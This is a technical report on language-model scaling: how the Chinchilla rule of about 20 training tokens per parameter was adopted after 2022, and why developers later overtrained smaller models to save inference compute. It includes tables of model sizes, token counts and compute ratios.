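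Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger change, the switch from the older LSTM design for language models to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5, which takes a larger budget.

They then consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models appears to rise by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but the same models stay twice as efficient as ordinary dense Transformers, so growth relative to those is 0%. Someone could therefore keep measuring rapid progress against a method that nobody uses any more, even if current methods had stopped improving.

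The constant factor of two is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues took it from earlier studies, and Forethought cites others in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. If those studies are right, growth measured against dense Transformers would also be above zero. Even if the factor of two is wrong, measured growth still depends on the reference method, since the same dependence appears with the two scaling rules.

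The growing gain estimates how much more compute developers would need today if they had kept following the Kaplan rule. But that comparison becomes less realistic as the budget rises. Even at GPT-3's budget, nobody built the model that the strict rule prescribed, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models it is unclear which rule, if any, the developers followed. A larger error is also easier to notice. Forethought argues that, for improvements of this kind in general, a better method stands out more clearly in larger experiments, even when researchers apply it badly. Laboratories would probably have found the mistake before it led them to use ten times as much compute as necessary.

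The change in method was one-time because a developer could switch from too little training text to the right amount only once, and more compute did not let it repeat the switch. Every later run that divides its compute well between model size and training text still avoids the old waste, and the compute saved grows with the budget. The developer's training efficiency rose once and stayed at the higher level, and any further rise had to come from other improvements.

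## How quickly did other developers adopt the new ratio?

DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper on 29 March 2022. About eleven months later, on 24 February 2023, Meta released LLaMA-65B, the first large open model (one whose parameters others can download) built to the paper's ratio. Several models trained on only one to three tokens per parameter came out in between, but their developers had probably chosen the sizes before they could read the paper.

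The table lists large models from March 2022 to July 2024, plus UL2, a smaller model with an unusually high ratio. The last column shows whether the developer chose the model's size before or after the paper appeared. For the later models, this is an inference from their release dates.

| Released | Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Size chosen |
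|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | To test the rule |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 | 780 | 1.4 | Before |
| May 2022 | UL2 20B | Google | 20 | 1,000 | 50 | Before |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176 | 366 | 2.1 | Before |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | 130 | 400 | 3.1 | Probably before |
| February 2023 | LLaMA-65B | Meta | 65 | 1,400 | 21 | After |
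| March 2023 | Falcon-40B | Technology Innovation Institute | 40 | 1,000 | 25 | After |
| July 2023 | Llama 2-70B | Meta | 70 | 2,000 | 29 | After |
| September 2023 | Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | 180 | 3,500 | 19 | After |
| June 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | 340 | 9,000 | 26 | After |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 | 15,600 | 39 | After |

The figures for UL2, BLOOM, GLM-130B and LLaMA come from the developers' own papers. Those for the later models come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a dated list of models with downloadable parameters. Epoch AI's ratio for LLaMA-65B is 22, because it counts the training text slightly differently. It also notes that the last trillion of Nemotron's 9 trillion tokens may be partly repeated text.

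The change was abrupt among large open models. BLOOM and GLM-130B, from the summer of 2022, were trained on two or three tokens per parameter. From LLaMA onwards, every dense model in Epoch AI's list with at least 40 billion parameters was trained on at least 19 tokens per parameter.

### Models already under way

Google presented PaLM within weeks of the Chinchilla paper, too soon to have redesigned it, so PaLM's low ratio is not evidence of what Google thought of the finding. Google also trained a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM for longer, and *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists its test scores before and after the extra training. The model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 15.9% to 23.7%, but its scores on four common-sense tests changed by less than one point.

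UL2's ratio of 50 tokens per parameter in May 2022 was an accident, not an early adoption of the new ratio. *UL2* (2022) says that little thought went into the number of parameters. Google's researchers had been training a 20-billion-parameter model for some time and decided to let it finish. The run took slightly more than a month, and the team stopped its experiments on 15 April, so training must have started by about the middle of March. UL2's ratio is also not strictly comparable with the others, because the model has separate networks for reading its input and writing its output, and each token passes through only one of them.

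BLOOM is the best-documented case of a model planned under the old rule. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how BigScience chose the model's size. The project had 18 weeks on a French public supercomputer, using 384 NVIDIA A100 chips. The team fitted its own scaling law to smaller English-language models, and the result was in line with Kaplan's. Under that law, the optimal model for BLOOM's budget would have 392 billion parameters and be trained on 165 billion tokens, or about 0.4 tokens per parameter.

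BigScience treated that as an upper limit on size. BLOOM had to learn 46 languages, some of them with little text, and the team wanted 300 to 400 billion tokens so that these languages would get enough training. That left enough compute for 160 to 200 billion parameters.

This decision avoided much of the waste before anyone on the team had heard of Chinchilla. By a new calculation with the corrected constants, the 392-billion-parameter model would have used 3.3 times the compute that a well-balanced model needs to reach the same loss. BLOOM, as BigScience trained it, used 1.5 times the compute that a well-balanced model needs to reach its loss. The team made the decision, contrary to its scaling law, because it cared about rare languages.

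Le Scao and colleagues write that the Chinchilla rule would have suggested about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens for their budget. They think they would have struggled to follow it even in hindsight, because good multilingual text was scarce and their dataset held only about a third of the tokens needed. The shortage may have mattered less than it seemed, because Muennighoff and colleagues later found that training on the same text up to four times did little harm, and three passes over BigScience's collection would have supplied a trillion tokens. It is less clear that repetition would have worked for the rarest languages.

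### A team that read the paper and kept its size

The developers of GLM-130B, a model for English and Chinese, started training on 6 May 2022, more than five weeks after the Chinchilla paper appeared. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites the Chinchilla finding that most large models were undertrained as the reason for processing as many tokens as possible. The developers had 96 servers for 60 days and had processed 400 billion tokens by 3 July.

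By the 6ND formula, that run used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly as much as GPT-3. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best use of that compute would have been a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Zeng and colleagues instead chose 130 billion parameters because that was the most a single server with eight 40-gigabyte chips could run at 16-bit precision. A model of 51 billion parameters would also have fitted easily.

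The team had other reasons to keep the model large. It set out to build an open model of about 100 billion parameters that was at least as good as GPT-3, and it wrote in its paper that new abilities had appeared suddenly in models of that size. It had also spent months finding out why such large models became unstable in training, and more than 30 trial runs had failed. Much of that work probably came before the Chinchilla paper, and a smaller model would have made part of it unnecessary. The team could still train for longer within its 60 days, but shrinking the model would have meant giving up its original aim.

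The simplified loss formula gives this compromise, at three tokens per parameter, a waste factor of only about 1.3, compared with 1.6 for GPT-3. In its closing list of lessons, the paper recommends more and better data and "more sufficient training" for future models.

### LLaMA follows the rule

Touvron and colleagues describe their method as "inspired by the Chinchilla scaling laws", and the largest LLaMA model closely fits the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its 65.2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the rule, the best model for that compute would have about 68 billion parameters and be trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Meta deliberately trained the smaller LLaMA models well past this ratio to make them cheaper to run.

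LLaMA-65B performed about as well as Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained with slightly more compute. LLaMA-65B scored higher on all five common-sense tests for which both models have results. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, it answered 73.0% of questions correctly with 64 examples in the prompt, compared with Chinchilla's 64.6%. It was a few points behind on the MMLU exam questions. A second company had therefore reproduced DeepMind's result at full scale in less than a year.

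It did so with ordinary equipment. Meta estimated that the 65-billion-parameter run would take about 21 days on 2,048 A100 chips, or about 1.03 million chip-hours. According to *BLOOM*, BigScience's run used 1.08 million chip-hours on the same 80-gigabyte version of the chip. Meta's more efficient software got about 1.4 times as much training compute from a similar number of chip-hours.

LLaMA-65B was much better than BLOOM in English. It came close to Chinchilla's 67.6% on MMLU, while BLOOM scored about 32%, going by the margins that Zeng and colleagues report. The ratio of text to parameters can explain only a small part of this gap, since BLOOM used only 1.5 times as much compute as it would have needed with a better ratio. BigScience trained BLOOM on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, while most of Meta's training text for LLaMA was English.

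### Did anyone find the rule earlier?

Other developers may have moved towards more text per parameter before March 2022, but the evidence is thin. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told an online meeting in 2021 that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3 but would use much more compute. Under the 6ND formula, using more compute on a model of the same size means training it on more tokens. This plan would be consistent with OpenAI knowing the new rule, but also with a simpler judgement that larger models had become too expensive to run. The account is second-hand and gives no ratio, so it is not enough to determine which explanation is right. OpenAI could also have changed the plan before training the model.

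The second sign comes from Anthropic, an AI developer founded by former OpenAI staff. It reportedly trained a model of 52 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, or about 8 tokens per parameter, and later a version on 850 billion, or about 16 per parameter. The first ratio is more than four times GPT-3's, and by the simplified formula it wastes only about 8% of the compute. If Anthropic chose that ratio before the Chinchilla paper, it already had most of the benefit. This would not show that Anthropic knew the best ratio, because developers can have other reasons to train a smaller model for longer. The later run would be evidence of independent discovery only if Anthropic had planned it before March 2022.

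DeepMind had an earlier hint that performance might depend on the amount of data more than people had thought. Hoffmann and colleagues point to the success of work from 2021 on models that look up passages in a large database while they predict text. In one such system, this effectively multiplied the number of tokens the model saw during training by about ten.

The experience of Le Scao and colleagues is better evidence that capable teams missed the rule. They had their own measurements and a strong reason to get the answer right, since they could do only one large run. They still reproduced the Kaplan result, and afterwards blamed this on not having matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, the same explanation Hoffmann's team had offered. The studies of 2024 traced most of the error to other faults in the experimental set-up. Whichever explanation is right, a team that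 used the usual methods for measuring scaling could easily repeat the mistake.

BigScience had even trained a model with a good ratio, as an engineering test. The model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 23 tokens per parameter. It scored 47.1% on a set of 27 language tasks, below the 49.3% of an OpenAI model that probably had about half as many parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. The team blamed poor English text in its web data. It could not have found the best ratio from a single run like this, because the effect of text quality hid any benefit from the ratio. Finding the rule required a set of runs that varied model size and the amount of text while keeping everything else the same.

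Google's study for PaLM 2 and DeepSeek's work later confirmed the rule, but both came too late to count as independent discoveries.

### Where the text came from

Developers willing to build a smaller model needed less text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a smaller model trained with GPT-3's compute needs about a trillion tokens, roughly three times what OpenAI used. Keeping GPT-3's 175 billion parameters required 3.7 trillion tokens according to one passage in the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, and more than 4.2 trillion according to another. The paper lists 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters, about the size of PaLM or MT-NLG.

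DeepMind already had enough text to train Chinchilla, but most open developers had to build larger datasets. Hoffmann and colleagues called for more work on datasets and speculated that extra text would help only if it was high quality.

BigScience's experience shows how slow careful data collection could be. *BLOOM* describes volunteers in many countries who proposed 252 sources, with at least 21 for each group of languages. Fluent speakers set the filters for each language, and the project asked some publishers for permission to use their text. The final dataset contained 341 billion tokens. A large web collection made up 38% of it, because the project still needed more text to reach the volume its compute required.

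Meta reached four times that amount by relying mostly on automatic filters. More than four fifths of LLaMA's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The largest part came from five snapshots of the archive from 2017 to 2020. Meta's software removed repeated lines, pages in other languages and low-quality text, then kept only pages that resembled those cited in Wikipedia. Meta added C4, a public dataset that other researchers had already cleaned, along with computer code, scientific papers, books and answers from the Stack Exchange websites.

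Nearly all of these sources existed before the Chinchilla paper. The main exception was Wikipedia, for which Touvron and colleagues used copies from June to August 2022. So other developers could have built a similar dataset earlier if they had seen a reason to. Meta trained on most of the text only once, but on Wikipedia and the books about twice.

A developer could get a trillion tokens from the open web, but not the same mixture of text that DeepMind had. LLaMA, which used only public text, was trained on 177 gigabytes of books and scientific papers, whereas DeepMind and Google had up to 2 terabytes of books. Touvron and colleagues suggest this as a reason for LLaMA's lower score on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge.

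Once developers had adopted the rule, training sets grew much faster than models, reversing the pattern of the years before 2022. Among the open models in the table, the largest training set grew from 1 trillion tokens in May 2022 to 15.6 trillion in July 2024, while the largest model grew from 176 billion to 405 billion parameters.

### What set the pace

The models released in spring and summer 2022 did not follow the new ratio because their training was already under way. BigScience needed about three and a half months to train BLOOM and had only one fixed allocation of time on its supercomputer. Starting again with a smaller model would have discarded finished work. BigScience added a little text at the end of the run, but it could not change the model's size.

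LLaMA came out eleven months after the Chinchilla paper, and collecting text probably took more of that time than training did. Its largest training run needed only about three weeks, and the GLM-130B run took 58 days. The dates of the Wikipedia copies in LLaMA's dataset suggest that Meta did not finish the dataset before August 2022, more than four months after the Chinchilla paper. That left about six months to train four models, test them and prepare the release. Meta has not published a full timeline, so some of that time may have been spent on other work.

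Developers could adopt the new ratio with existing chips and network designs. LLaMA's network included several recent improvements, but Meta took them from published work, and the rule had worked for Chinchilla without most of them. Developers also needed no inside knowledge from DeepMind, because the paper described its methods and listed the recommended number of tokens for models from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters. Another laboratory could look up the right size for its budget in an afternoon. Following the rule required no extra compute, as long as the developer accepted a smaller model.

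Some teams may have found it hard to accept a smaller model. For two years, models had usually been compared by parameter count, and both BigScience and the GLM team had set out to build one with more than 100 billion parameters. LLaMA's developers instead aimed for the best performance at a given running cost, which made a smaller model an advantage.

Very large models took longer to reach the new ratio because few organisations could pay for the necessary compute in 2022. Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, more than 17 months after the Chinchilla paper, was the first open model in the table to combine GPT-3's size with about 20 tokens per parameter. It used 3.5 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, close to what the paper had listed for 175 billion parameters. That is about 12 times GPT-3's compute.

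### The delay for open and closed developers

Open developers took about eleven months after the paper to release a model, or perhaps five to ten months to finish training one. The upper end of that range assumes that Meta released LLaMA soon after training it, and the lower end assumes that Meta started training as soon as the training text was ready. The estimate depends heavily on Meta, but Falcon-40B followed within three weeks of LLaMA. At least two developers must therefore have been working to similar ratios at the same time, so the delay was probably not specific to Meta.

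The delay is much harder to estimate for closed developers, which don't release their models' parameters. DeepMind had no delay, since it trained Chinchilla before publishing the result, but most of the others have stopped reporting model sizes and token counts. OpenAI disclosed neither when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the ratios cited for that model are outside estimates that the company has not confirmed. Ho and colleagues thought it unlikely that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 without a better understanding of scaling, but that is a judgement about what a well-informed laboratory would do.

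Some closed developers already had enough text to start a run at the new ratio soon after reading the paper. Google, for example, had collected 2.81 trillion tokens for LaMDA, twice what Chinchilla used. If preparation took a few months and training took one to four, such a developer could have had a finished model roughly three to nine months after March 2022. A laboratory that had found the rule by itself would have been faster, and one in the middle of a long run would have been slower. Release dates do not narrow this range much, because a company can test a finished model for months before announcing it.

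## Why did ratios soon rise far above twenty tokens per parameter?

The Chinchilla rule minimises training compute and leaves out the compute later used for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. This omission matters little for a research model with few users but a great deal for a commercial product, which needs about two operations per parameter for every token it processes or generates, for as long as it stays in service.

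Meta argued in the LLaMA paper that, for a given level of performance, the best model is the one that runs fastest, even if another would be quicker to train. Meta read the Chinchilla paper as recommending about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters, but found that its own 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion. It therefore trained only its largest model at close to 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio was 43 for the 33-billion model, 77 for the 13-billion model and 149 for the 7-billion model (6.7 billion before rounding).

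LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters, and it could run on a single V100, a chip that was already several years old. With 64 examples in the prompt, it answered 64.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 64.6% for Chinchilla. It was further behind on Natural Questions, at 31.9% against 35.5%.

### Adding inference to the budget

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned Meta's argument into a calculation. Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana's team, at the software company Databricks, fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total compute:

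total compute = 6ND + 2NT.

T is the number of tokens that users will send to the model and receive from it over its lifetime. Each of these tokens takes a third as much compute as a training token.

Sardana and colleagues show that no formula gives the best N and D directly once T is above zero, so they solve for them numerically. But the condition that the best model must satisfy is simple to derive. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% smaller. The size term of the loss, A/N^α, rises by α per cent, and extra training text has to bring the data term, B/D^β, down by the same amount. The saving on the whole bill matches the cost of that text when

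α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + T/(3D)).

With no users, T is zero and this is the Chinchilla condition. The more tokens the model will serve, the larger the size term should be relative to the data term, which means a smaller model and more text. If both exponents are one third and the best ratio without users is 20, the condition becomes

D/N = 20 × (1 + T/(3D))^3.

A model that serves as many tokens as it trained on should then have about 47 training tokens per parameter, and one that serves three times as many should have 160. Inference makes little difference when a model serves far fewer tokens than it trained on, and Sardana and colleagues report the same pattern from their numerical solutions.

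### A model half the size of Chinchilla

A worked example shows how much training compute a developer has to give up. Its figures and those in the table below are new calculations that use the constants Besiroglu and colleagues corrected.

Chinchilla's predicted reducible loss is 0.1567. A model with 35 billion parameters, half as many, has a size term of 0.1037, which leaves 0.0530 for the data term. Solving

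2,085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.0530

gives D = 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training this model takes 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, so the smaller model needs 30% more training compute. It then saves 70 billion operations on every token it serves. The extra 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP is recovered after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which would take about eight months at 10 billion tokens a day.

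The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. All five models have the same predicted loss.

| Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Tokens served before it beats Chinchilla (trillions) | Tokens served at which this size is best (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (Chinchilla) | 1.4 | 20 | 1.0 | – | about 0 |
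| 50 | 2.1 | 42 | 1.06 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 35 | 3.6 | 104 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 16 | 810 | 3.3 | 14 | 140 |
| 15 | 76 | 5,100 | 12 | 57 | 1,500 |

The last two columns differ because a model can use less total compute than Chinchilla without being the best choice. At 2.5 trillion served tokens, the 35-billion-parameter model uses the same total compute as Chinchilla, while the 50-billion-parameter model uses 7% less than either.

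Making the model slightly smaller takes little extra training compute, because the loss changes so little near the compute-optimal split. Going from 70 to 50 billion parameters at the same loss takes only 6% more training compute and cuts the compute needed to run the model by 29%. The extra training compute rises steeply as the model shrinks further. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, the size term alone exceeds Chinchilla's whole reducible loss, so according to the formula no amount of training text would be enough to match Chinchilla.

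The comparison also depends on the constants. With the rounded values printed in the Chinchilla paper, the 35-billion-parameter model would need only 2.4 trillion tokens and would take 16% less compute to train than Chinchilla, so it would be the better choice even if nobody used it.

Sardana and colleagues used the original constants. In their main example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead would save 17% of the total compute. But under the original constants, the larger model is already trained on about 48 tokens per parameter. Under the corrected constants that ratio is 20, and switching to the 7-billion-parameter model saves about 28%, so the correction strengthens the case for the smaller model in this example.

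### Operations and dollars

Counting operations understates the cost of inference. A chip can work on many training tokens in parallel, but a model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. Sardana and colleagues cite typical utilisation of 40% to 60% of a chip's peak speed in training and as little as 1% when a model generates text in small batches. They therefore divide each part of the bill by its utilisation u and multiply it by a price per operation, p:

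cost = 6ND × p_train/u_train + 2N × p_inf × (T_in/u_in + T_out/u_out).

T_in is the number of tokens in users' requests, and T_out is the number in the answers. The model can process a whole request at once, so utilisation for T_in is close to its level in training.

The team assumed 50% hardware utilisation for training and for reading requests, but 1% for writing answers. It also assumed that requests averaged 70 tokens and answers 215. To match the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model over 1.5 billion requests, training a 16-billion-parameter model on 3.35 trillion tokens, or about 210 per parameter, would cut the total cost by 17%. Those requests and their answers come to only about 430 billion tokens, roughly an eighth of the training text.

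Under the same assumptions about utilisation, and with equal prices per operation, the average served token costs about 38 times what its operation count implies. The half-size Chinchilla would then recover its extra training cost after about 70 billion tokens instead of 2.5 trillion. That figure is probably too low for a large provider, which can use its chips better by answering many users in one batch. Storing the parameters at lower precision also makes inference cheaper, and Sardana's team included this in its prices. The break-even point for a busy service probably lies between the two figures.

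### Does the loss formula hold at such ratios?

These calculations extend the formula well beyond the data used to fit it. Sardana and colleagues estimated that most of the Chinchilla runs used fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, though Kricheli and colleagues found some as high as 341. To test higher ratios, Sardana's team trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on ordinary web text and code, without repeating any of it. The ratios ranged from 10 to 10,000, but only the smallest model went above 1,000.

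The loss kept falling for every model tested, and average scores on a broad collection of tests kept improving. An earlier analysis by Harm de Vries had suggested that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never match the compute-optimal model's loss, however long it trained, but the experiments found no sign of such a limit.

But at high ratios, loss fell more slowly than the formula predicted. The team first fitted the formula to the runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, then added longer runs step by step. The estimate of the loss that no model can remove rose from 0.17 in the first fit to 1.45 in the fit to all 47 runs, which is much closer to the Chinchilla values, and the predicted curves flattened out sooner. A developer who fits the formula only at ordinary ratios will therefore overestimate how much extra training text helps.

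This is more a warning about the method than a measurement of the error in Chinchilla's own constants, because the models and the text were different. The 150-million-parameter model supplied all the evidence above 1,000 tokens per parameter, and none of the fits described it well. In the table above, the 35-billion-parameter model, at 104 tokens per parameter, is near the range of the Chinchilla runs, so its figures are fairly reliable. The figures for 15 and 20 billion parameters probably understate how much text those models would need.

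### Small models with trillions of tokens

Within months of the LLaMA paper, developers raised the ratios further. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and every size of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. The smallest models therefore had the highest ratios, as with GPT-3 in 2020, but this time the developers chose those ratios to make the models cheap to run. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta writes that it trained the smaller models much longer than is compute-optimal, and that they perform better than compute-optimal models that cost the same to run. Only the largest Llama 3 model was close to the size Meta estimated to be compute-optimal.

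Developers in other countries also raised their ratios. Epoch AI lists three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models with about 72 billion parameters each. Alibaba increased the training text from 3 to 18 trillion tokens across these generations, so the ratio rose from 42 in November 2023 to 96 in June 2024 and 248 in September 2024.

The table shows some of the dense models. The last column is each model's training compute divided by the minimum compute that could reach the same predicted loss with the best split between model size and amount of training text. These ratios are again new calculations with the corrected constants.

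| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute used, relative to the least needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2023 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 149 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2-7B | 2023 | 7 | 2.0 | 286 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 70 | 15 | 214 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3-8B | 2024 | 8 | 15 | 1,875 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 73 | 18 | 248 | 1.8 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 32 | 14 | 438 | 2.4 |
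| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 7 | 6.1 | 869 | 3.3 |

The token count for Olmo, an open model, comes from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which also lists 11.2 trillion tokens for another small model, SmolLM3. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, give 857 tokens per parameter for Google's Gemma-7B and 889 for Gemma 2-9B. These ratios are a little over 40 times the Chinchilla rule, although the paper describes 857 and 889 as multiples of the recommended ratio.

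Overtraining raises the training compute needed to reach a given loss, so it reduces the training efficiency that the 2022 correction improved. Meta deliberately trained Llama 3-70B with 1.7 times the compute needed for its loss, close to the 1.6 times that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 by mistake.

Meta used extra compute to train Llama 3-70B but got a model that takes less compute to run. The model needing the least training compute to reach the same predicted loss would have had about 185 billion parameters and used more than two and a half times as much compute to serve each token. For GPT-3's loss, that model would have had about 41 billion parameters, so OpenAI's choice of 175 billion increased the compute needed for both training and inference, and correcting that mistake saved compute on both. A developer who goes on to overtrain uses more compute for training to save compute on inference,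 and its training methods have not become any more efficient.

The ratios also give a rough idea of the demand that would justify them. If the only aim were to minimise total operations, 15 trillion training tokens would be the best choice for a 70-billion-parameter model that served about 65 trillion tokens, or for an 8-billion-parameter model that served about 190 trillion. With Sardana's assumptions about utilisation, the numbers of served tokens fall to about 1.7 trillion and 5 trillion. Meta may not have made this calculation, and it does not pay for all use of the models, because anyone can download them.

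Loss formulas from 2022 are a poor guide to the quality of newer models. By the corrected formula, no model with fewer than 10.7 billion parameters can match Chinchilla's loss. Yet the fine-tuned version of Llama 3-8B scored 69.4% on the MMLU exam questions, ahead of Chinchilla's 67.6%, and Meta used only about 20% more training compute. Meta credits its gains to better and more varied text as well as to scale, and a quarter of its final mixture was mathematical and reasoning text. Fine-tuning may have helped too. The comparison shows how much a small model could achieve by 2024, but not how much of the gain came from the higher ratio.

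### Two ratios for a mixture-of-experts model

Most of the largest open models since the end of 2024 use a mixture-of-experts design. Many of their layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 22 tokens per total parameter or 400 per active parameter.

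| Model | Year | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 484 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 | 40 | 28.5 | 38 | 713 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 21 | 673 |
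| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 | 13 | 32 | 113 | 2,460 |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's list. The others are calculated from the sizes and token counts in the developers' reports, *GLM-5* (2026), by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The total for GLM-5 includes a second training stage for long documents and agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps by itself.

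The number of active parameters determines the compute, while the total determines how much memory the model occupies. The loss depends on both, because experts that are idle for one token are used for others. Given the same text, a model like DeepSeek-V3 should therefore perform better than a dense model with 37 billion parameters and worse than one with 671 billion. It looks compute-optimal at 22 tokens per total parameter and heavily overtrained at 400 tokens per active parameter, but the rule of 20 came from dense models and does not apply directly to either count.

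Experiments on such models don't yet settle how overtrained the recent ones are. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a scaling law with separate terms for total and active parameters, but its runs cover only 10.8 to 70 tokens per active parameter and at most 2.7 billion active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost ten times the highest of those ratios and 18 times as many active parameters as the largest model in those runs.

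Between DeepSeek's V3 and V4-Pro, training tokens grew by a factor of 2.2 and total parameters by a factor of 2.4, but active parameters, the ones used for each token, grew by a factor of only 1.3. DeepSeek used most of the added training compute to train on more text, and enlarged the model mainly with parameters that are idle for any given token. Because active parameters drive the running cost, this limited how much that cost rose.

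Moonshot AI made a larger jump with Kimi K3, released in July 2026. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives it 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, with 16 of 896 experts active for each token. To keep Kimi K2's ratio of 484 tokens per active parameter, Moonshot would have needed about 50 trillion training tokens. If it used 33 trillion, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the ratio would be 317.

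### Longer answers and help from larger models

Erdil says the surge in demand after ChatGPT was a main reason leading models became smaller in 2023 and 2024. He inferred the sizes of closed models partly from their prices and speed. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which also ran at least twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. He estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, possibly off by a factor of two, while GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion. Better software or thinner profit margins could explain part of the price drop, but they are less likely to also explain the higher speed.

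The case for a smaller model is stronger when the model reasons at length before it answers. Erdil notes that a model may write ten hidden tokens for every one it shows, so the same number of requests produces many more served tokens, which raises T in the formula. Users also have to wait for the whole chain of reasoning.

A small model can also make up for some of its weakness by reasoning for longer. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the Flash version performs comparably to the Pro version on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget. Flash has 13 billion active parameters to Pro's 49 billion, so it can generate nearly four times as many tokens with the same compute, ignoring the compute used for attention. Flash still trails Pro on tests of knowledge and on the hardest agentic tasks, and DeepSeek attributes the knowledge gap to Flash's smaller size.

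Roberts and colleagues studied a simpler way of using extra inference, which is to let a model attempt each problem several times. They set one limit on training compute and another on inference, where a model with N parameters that makes k attempts costs 2Nk per token. A smaller model gets more attempts. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of the k attempts is right:

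pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

where p is the chance of success on one attempt.

The team used 85 of the models that Porian and colleagues had trained and added 21 with higher ratios of tokens to parameters. In the main comparison, every model had a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters solved 49.9% of the problems. The best model from the ordinary range had 455 million parameters and solved 27.3%. By the 6ND formula, the first had about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the second about 21. Overtrained models also did best on the other seven tasks.

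Those results exaggerate what most users would gain. The small model had 27 attempts and the larger one only two, and pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which helps only if someone can recognise the correct one. A program can check computer code or a formal proof, but there is no such test for an essay. The models also had fewer than a billion parameters, and on three of the tasks even the better model solved less than 2% of the problems. The study is therefore weak evidence about the best ratio for a large model, though it is good evidence that repeated attempts favour smaller ones.

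Long reasoning also requires attention computation, which the 2NT term leaves out. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that inference gives developers a reason to depart from the older compute-optimal splits, and its compute formula includes attention. Attention computation grows with the length of the text, and developers can reduce it without removing parameters. DeepSeek did so by redesigning attention. For a passage of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, although it has more active parameters. For very long tasks, a better attention method can save more computation than a higher ratio of tokens to parameters would.

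Distillation from a larger model makes overtraining more attractive because it makes the small model better than training on text alone would. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably made this way. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models after their main training. The token-to-parameter ratio omits the compute spent on the larger model, so it understates the total compute used to produce the small one. DeepSeek-V4 instead uses distillation to combine several specialist models of the same design into one.

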